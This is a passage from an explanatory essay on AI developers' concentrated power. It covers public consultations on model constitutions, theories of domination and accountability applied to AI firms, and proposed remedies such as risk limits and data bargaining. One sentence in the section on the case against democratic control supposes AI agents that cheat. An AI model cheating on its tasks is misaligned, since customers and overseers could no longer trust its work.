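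Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which democracy ends without anyone being able to say exactly when. Elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, but behind the scenes a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

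The 23 percent figure is less exact than it looks. According to nonplus, it mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in such guesses can change the result a lot. Suppose a route to power requires three steps. Three careful people could easily put the chance of each step, once the one before it has happened, at 40, 50 and 60 percent. Their estimates for the whole route would then be 6.4, 12.5 and 21.6 percent.

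Breaking the problem into routes is still useful because a critic can say which step seems wrong and why. Someone who thinks governments are too slow to notice a company gaining power would raise the 8 percent. But a single author's estimate can't show whether this danger is greater or smaller than others, and it isn't evidence that any group is planning to take over. It also can't confirm the expert panel's 18 percent, which covers a much wider range of harms over only five years.

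### When the public writes the rules

Opinion polls measure views about AI in general. Some developers have gone further and asked members of the public how a model should behave.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 trial by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, used an online platform called Polis to propose more than 1,100 rules and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept the rules that both groups supported. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written for its model Claude. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

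The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language understanding, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, such as age and disability. Anthropic didn't have to use the public's constitution and didn't adopt it as a whole, but in 2024 it added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

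The drawback of choosing rules that both groups liked is that the developer decides the questions they disagreed on. For example, the groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public's constitution left the question out. Training still has to push a model one way or the other on such questions.

OpenAI's programme of the same year, *Democratic Inputs to AI*, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. The teams held online discussions and had participants compare values, among other methods. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments were not meant to bind it, at least for the time being, and no model changed as a direct result of them.

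A 2025 trial, *Collective Alignment*, was more closely tied to an actual product. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank a model's possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared the rankings with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes, then accepted some, postponed others and rejected a few, including one that would have allowed more political material tailored to particular groups.

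That rejection may have been wise, since tailored political messages can be used to manipulate voters. But it shows that the power lay with OpenAI, which chose the questions, recruited the participants, interpreted the disagreements and made the final decision.

In 2025 several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, also consulted the public together through a forum on AI agents organised by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants in the lab's forums read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer a survey. The results are advisory, but if several developers followed the same advice, their models could become more alike for a reason that many people would welcome.

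Anthropic relied less on the public for the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Its staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

| Exercise | Who took part | What changed | Was the company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model; later, one principle for Claude 3 | No |
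| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they consulted | No model directly | No |
| OpenAI's Collective Alignment, 2025 | More than 1,000 people around the world | Parts of the Model Spec | No |
| Stanford's industry forum, 2025 | Members of the public | Advice to several companies | No |
| Claude's new constitution, 2026 | Anthropic's staff, outside experts and Claude models | The rules for Claude | Anthropic wrote the rules itself |

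Participants in these exercises helped decide how a finished model should answer. Nobody asked them whether the company should train a more powerful one, which languages it should spend more on, or how much risk of disaster would be too much.

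## What accountability requires when nobody conspired

Political theorists have long studied how some questions never come up for public decision, and whether anyone is to blame. They mostly wrote about city politics, large corporations and clothing factories, so some parts of their theories fit AI better than others.

### Questions that never come up

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised researchers who looked for power only in open decisions. They used "nondecision-making" to mean limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Suppose a town council argues for a year about the colour of a factory's fence, and nobody dares to mention the smoke. The factory's owner might lose the vote on the fence, and a researcher who read only the minutes would think the owner was weak.

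Under this definition, nondecision-making requires someone to limit the agenda. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this when it chose the questions in its own consultations. But no developer had to keep Javanese off the agenda in Congress, because hardly anyone had tried to put it there. An issue's absence is evidence of nondecision-making only if people wanted to raise it and something stopped them.

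Bachrach and Baratz also define power strictly. A has power over B if the two are in conflict and B gives in for fear of losing something that matters more to him than getting his way. In their example, an armed sentry orders people to halt. The sentry has power only over someone who stops because of the gun. A soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries isn't responding to power. If an intruder rushes the gate and gets shot, the sentry has used force rather than power.

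President Trump's threat to prosecute companies that slowed down was an attempt to use power in this sense. A developer that includes little Fijian in its training data isn't using such power, because it has threatened nobody and Fijian speakers haven't given in to anything. The speakers are still worse off, so a theory built on threats can't cover everything that developers decide for other people.

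### Why governments defer to business

Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why elected governments give companies so much freedom. Blokland sets out the argument in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Voters punish a government for unemployment and slow growth, but companies decide where to build and whom to hire. A government can forbid things but can't order a company to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Lindblom called the result the "privileged position of business". It doesn't require corruption, because an official who understands the economy "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured".

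Blokland gives the example of Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with about 2.5 million people, which was to start with 12,000 workers. Officials had to change zoning plans to get it built, and the project involved clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. A neighbouring state had also wanted the factory, and its politicians argued afterwards about who was to blame for losing it.

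Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that many reforms automatically bring punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers who couldn't afford it would cut jobs, even if none of them meant to retaliate. In this account, the market discourages change but doesn't stop it completely.

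AI has made governments unusually dependent on a few companies' investments. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Railway spending was 2.24 percent a year between 1870 and 1890, when business alliances bribed politicians to ignore their monopolies. Zuckerman fears that kind of politics will return. If Lindblom was right, even an honest politician would hesitate to upset an industry this large.

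This may help explain why popular rules don't become law. *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the autumn in which 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported tougher federal rules for AI. The White House accord that the companies signed in September created no new legal requirements. But Congress also fails to pass popular bills that no industry opposes, so the gap between public opinion and law isn't proof of business influence.

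Lindblom's theory works less well when businesses want different things. In September the heads of several AI companies wanted to slow down, but the head of Nvidia didn't. Trump threatened the companies instead of deferring to them. But he was pushing for faster development, as Lindblom would expect a politician to do.

### Harm without a culprit

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the philosopher Iris Marion Young asks who is responsible when an injustice has thousands of causes. Her main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories. A factory owner at the end of such a chain could often say truthfully that competitors would undercut anyone who paid higher wages.

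Young calls this structural injustice. People and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together they put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while others benefit.

People usually assign responsibility by looking for someone who caused a harm knowingly and without a good excuse. Young calls this the liability model and reserves it for cases such as a manager who breaks labour law. For structural injustice, Young adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who contributes to the process that produces the injustice shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they aren't to blame. Young draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that those in a position to do more have greater obligations.

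If an AI model handles Javanese badly, the contributors include people who run web crawls, engineers who write filters, developers who decide how much of each language to use, and customers who pay mainly for English. Replacing one company's executives would change little. But OpenAI can do far more about the problem than a schoolteacher in Java, and by O'Neill's argument it has a greater obligation to try.

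A chatbot's poor Javanese isn't necessarily an injustice by Young's definition, because clumsy poems hardly deprive anyone of the means to develop their abilities. It could become one if clinics, schools and employers came to depend on AI and people who spoke only Javanese got worse treatment, worse lessons and fewer interviews.

Young's model also has a practical weakness. Responsibility shared by millions of people is easy to ignore, and it gives nobody in particular the right to question or penalise a company.

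### Power that nobody abuses

A developer can also have too much power over people it treats well. Philip Pettit's theory starts from the Roman idea that a slave with a gentle master is still a slave. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but allows free speech at election time, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

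Domination, in this theory, is the power to interfere more or less at will in another person's choices, whether or not the holder uses it. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening any of these. In Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit explains that it isn't enough for the person with this power to be "really nice to you".

Pettit thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can sometimes provide this as well as law can. Suppose a translation firm has built its service on Claude, and Anthropic can change the firm's terms or close its account. The firm's owner would have little to fear if the firm could move to another model in an afternoon, but would depend on Anthropic's goodwill if moving would take a year and the firm had no way to appeal.

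Marciniak (2026) proposes a similar test in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, which analyzes human rights in the EU. Companies exercise "private governance" when their contracts and technical choices set important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. The risk to rights is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them.

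Anthropic's old promise to pause shows how domination differs from bad behaviour. The company made the promise voluntarily and was free to drop it. Even if it uses that freedom wisely, people outside the company depend on its judgement and can't make it pause.

But domination doesn't cover every risk a developer imposes. Pettit is concerned with knowing interference in someone's choices, so a company that causes a disaster by accident may have done something terribly wrong without interfering in that way. A company that leaves Fijian out of its training data hasn't taken away an option that Fijian speakers used to have. The theory applies much better to a customer who depends on the developer.

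Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the more serious complaint is subordination, which means having to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains, this can include having less power than others over what third parties do. Almost everybody seems to have less of that power than the chief executive of a frontier developer. But Kolodny limits subordination to individuals in genuine relationships, so someone in Fiji who has never dealt with Sam Altman probably wouldn't count as subordinate to him.

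### Who can demand an explanation

A company can have great power and still be accountable for how it uses it. Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* can be used to check whether it is. An actor is accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

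Bovens developed the definition for European Union institutions, but it applies to companies too. Developers often publish information or consult the public, but under this definition neither is accountability by itself. There may be no particular forum that examines what they publish. Consultation happens before a decision, and the people consulted can't judge the result or impose a consequence.

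| Decision | Actor | Forum | Explanation | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Executives and data teams | Courts, for copyright; none for the overall mix | Mostly secret unless a court demands it | Whether copying was lawful | Damages or a settlement |
| Languages | Researchers who choose the mix and the tests | None with any authority; academics audit finished models | Rare: 2 of 41 releases adequately described their languages | Published test scores | Some bad publicity |
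| Investment | Chief executives and boards | Shareholders | Regular financial reports | Votes and share prices | Lower share price; removal, unless the founder controls the votes |
| Acceptable risk | Chief executives, with safety committees | Boards, state regulators and invited evaluators | Safety frameworks and risk reports | Whether the company followed its own policy and described the risks honestly | Fines for breaking disclosure rules; bad publicity |

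Accountability is most complete for investment decisions, where companies answer to their owners. Shareholders can punish Alphabet for spending too much on data centres, but they have no particular reason to ask whether the money should have gone into AI for farmers who can't pay.

Decisions about acceptable risk have the most new forums. METR has employee-like access to Anthropic and has publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. Bovens accepts that accountability can rest on a self-imposed obligation, such as a voluntary audit, and that bad publicity can count as a consequence. This arrangement is therefore a form of accountability, but a weak one, because Anthropic created the obligation itself.

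Accountability also comes mainly after the fact. Bovens notes that it also helps prevent harm, because people who expect to explain themselves may take more care. If a hiring tool rejects good applicants, an explanation and compensation can repair much of the damage. They can't do that after a catastrophe, so somebody outside the company would have to judge the risk before the company took it.

The row for languages is nearly empty. A Hausa speaker who wants to know why a model handles Hausa so poorly can read an academic audit, but has no authority to go to that could get a reason from the developer. No one had to arrange this gap, because parliaments and courts create forums when enough people complain, and people usually don't complain about a decision they don't know anyone made.

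### The case against more democratic control

Marciniak stresses that concentration doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights, and that large companies can provide reliable services and make sophisticated tools widely available. Developers also face pressure that isn't in the table. A customer who dislikes Claude can switch to ChatGPT or run an open-weight model, and a developer whose agents cheat will probably lose business long before a regulator finishes a rule about cheating.

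Lindblom argued that customers have only a veto. They can refuse what is on sale, but the company decides what to make, which technology to use and where to build. Someone killed in an attack that a stranger planned with AI may never have been a customer. Leaving a company is therefore a poor remedy for risks to other people, though it works well for customers who object to high prices or rude chatbots.

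The companies also know more than anyone else about their models. Officials who didn't understand a new system could easily ban something harmless and allow something dangerous. But outsiders know less partly because the companies withhold information. Even when a company has a safety reason for redacting evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment, the redaction still leaves officials less informed.

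In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) argues that the demand for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI rests on weak grounds, overlaps with what existing institutions already do, and uses up resources in ways that can cause new injustices. If 1,000 citizens spent two hours on each of 500 decisions a year, that would take a million hours, as much as 500 people working full time. Retired engineers would also find it easier to take part than nurses on night shifts, so participation could give more influence to people who already have plenty.

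Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible but are misconceptions. Part of the trouble is that people don't agree on what "democratizing AI" means. Technology companies often use it to mean giving more people access to AI or a share in its benefits. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that democracy is a fair and equal way of making collective decisions, which neither wider access nor shared benefits provides.

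But a fair procedure doesn't require everyone to attend meetings. A parliament can decide how much risk is acceptable and give a specialist agency the job of enforcing the limit. Himmelreich's objections to mass participation don't apply to this arrangement, and Himmelreich favours making existing public institutions more democratic.

Elected bodies can still treat minorities badly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises "homogenizing democracy", in which people assume the majority has the right values and organise all of society around them. The alternative is a democracy whose rules also restrain the majority, such as by stopping Christians from forcing other people to go to church. Voters who controlled what AI could say about religion might not restrain themselves.

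Foreigners have even less protection, because they can't vote. If Americans decided which languages the leading models should handle, they would have no more reason than shareholders do to pay for better Nepali, and a student in Kathmandu would still depend on decisions made far away.

Governments are also a rival concentration of power, and unlike AI companies, they can imprison people. Most of the routes to extreme power in Forethought's estimate involve a head of government. Moving decisions from five chief executives to one president would put them in fewer hands, and companies that can refuse a government's demands can protect people from it.

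Pettit holds that the state's power needs checks, just as companies' power does. It therefore matters which public institution acts. A law that courts can review and a later parliament can repeal differs from a president's threat, even when both push a company in the same direction.

### What each remedy would change

When AI developers make decisions separately, there is no conspiracy for a court to stop, so remedies need to change the conditions under which the companies make those decisions.

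| Remedy | Structural cause it would remove | Main cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition enforcement | A few suppliers' control over chips, clouds and developers | Less money for developers from their suppliers | More companies make the same choices |
| Binding risk limits | The penalty for being careful alone | Useful models arrive later | Legislators set weak limits that nobody can measure |
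| Public models and purchases | Too little revenue from some languages and uses | Taxpayers have to keep paying | The models fall behind and few people use them |
| Collective bargaining over data | Each supplier's weakness when acting alone | More expensive training data | Developers do without the data |
| International rules | Fear that other countries will carry on | Years of negotiation, or benefits lost to a ban | Countries sign principles that nobody enforces |

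**Competition enforcement.** An authority could stop a cloud company from owning shares in the developers it supplies, or require services to be compatible so that customers can switch easily. Easier switching reduces the dependence that worries Pettit. But a ban on such shareholdings would have blocked Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient, and would add independent public research, a say for workers, and a right to have decisions reviewed. Judging by the models of radio stations and AI races, new rivals may also chase the same customers and be less cautious.

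Young describes the usual argument for labour standards, which is that they keep less scrupulous employers from underselling decent ones. A binding risk limit would similarly protect careful AI developers, whose main excuse for hurrying is that others will. The limit would have to apply to the whole industry's combined risk, because small risks from individual models add up. If the law allowed each new model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies released 100 models a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 percent every year.

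Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new kind of AI, either. A regulator would have to rely on things it can check, such as whether an outside evaluator has approved the safeguards. And if Lindblom was right, legislators afraid of losing data centres would choose a limit the companies could easily meet.

Binding rules could also cover language support. Kornbluh points out that communications companies once had public-interest duties at every level, from the networks to the content, and that digital companies have few or none. Regulators made telephone companies connect remote homes that were expensive to reach. A similar duty might require a large developer to meet a minimum standard in the main languages of every country where it sells, though the developer could respond by leaving the smaller countries.

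Switzerland's publicly funded model, Apertus, includes languages that no company would find profitable to support. But improving Apertus doesn't oblige OpenAI to change anything, and a state that wants to stay near the frontier has to pay again for every new model. A minister might also try to influence a national model's answers about the government.

Lindblom suggested another way to use public money. He disliked central planning, but noted that governments can steer private production by buying things, as they already do with roads and rockets. Suppose it would cost a developer $6 million to add a language that would bring in only $5 million. A government could offer $1.5 million for a model that passed a test in that language, and the developer would gain $0.5 million by adding it. The payment would be much cheaper than training a national model, but the developer might train for the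 test and neglect everything else that speakers need.

**Collective bargaining over data.** In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that writers, researchers and others form organisations to negotiate with developers over pay, permitted uses and reporting. They argue that competition otherwise pushes the price of information towards zero, because information costs almost nothing to copy. If 1,000 news sites each supply 0.1 percent of a developer's training text, the developer loses little when one site refuses to take part, but has to bargain if all 1,000 refuse together.

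Suppliers who agree on terms among themselves may break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for a safe harbour. Some developers want a similar exemption for safety, but this one would strengthen the suppliers who bargain with them. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because the companies have political influence. They also doubt that open-weight models would be enough, because profiting from those takes capital too.

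The bargaining would create a forum that could question developers about training data. The table of accountability shows that such a forum is mostly missing. But the bargaining would help some groups much more than others. A developer that badly wants recent news will pay for it, while one that sees no profit in Fijian has no reason to bargain with people who write in it. OpenAI could also pay higher prices for data more easily than a new company could. And developers might avoid paying by using text that other AI models wrote, or copies of the articles on sites that hadn't joined the bargaining.

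**International rules.** When one country sets a limit, companies and politicians can still argue that other countries will carry on. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Many governments could agree to terms this broad, but they could also easily sign without changing anything.

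International negotiations can become a reason to delay rules at home. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, agrees that no democracy can regulate these companies alone, but says that international efforts make no progress without American support and that Washington is "captured by the interests of a few tech titans".

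Unlike the compact, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bind American developers whether or not they agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

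The bill could deprive people of medical and scientific advances, and as the title of Reason's article suggests, a broad list of traits might cover products already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would do little to ease the fear of foreign rivals unless other countries adopted similar laws. With either one, Americans would also be deciding for everyone, since people abroad who might gain safety or lose a treatment would have no vote.
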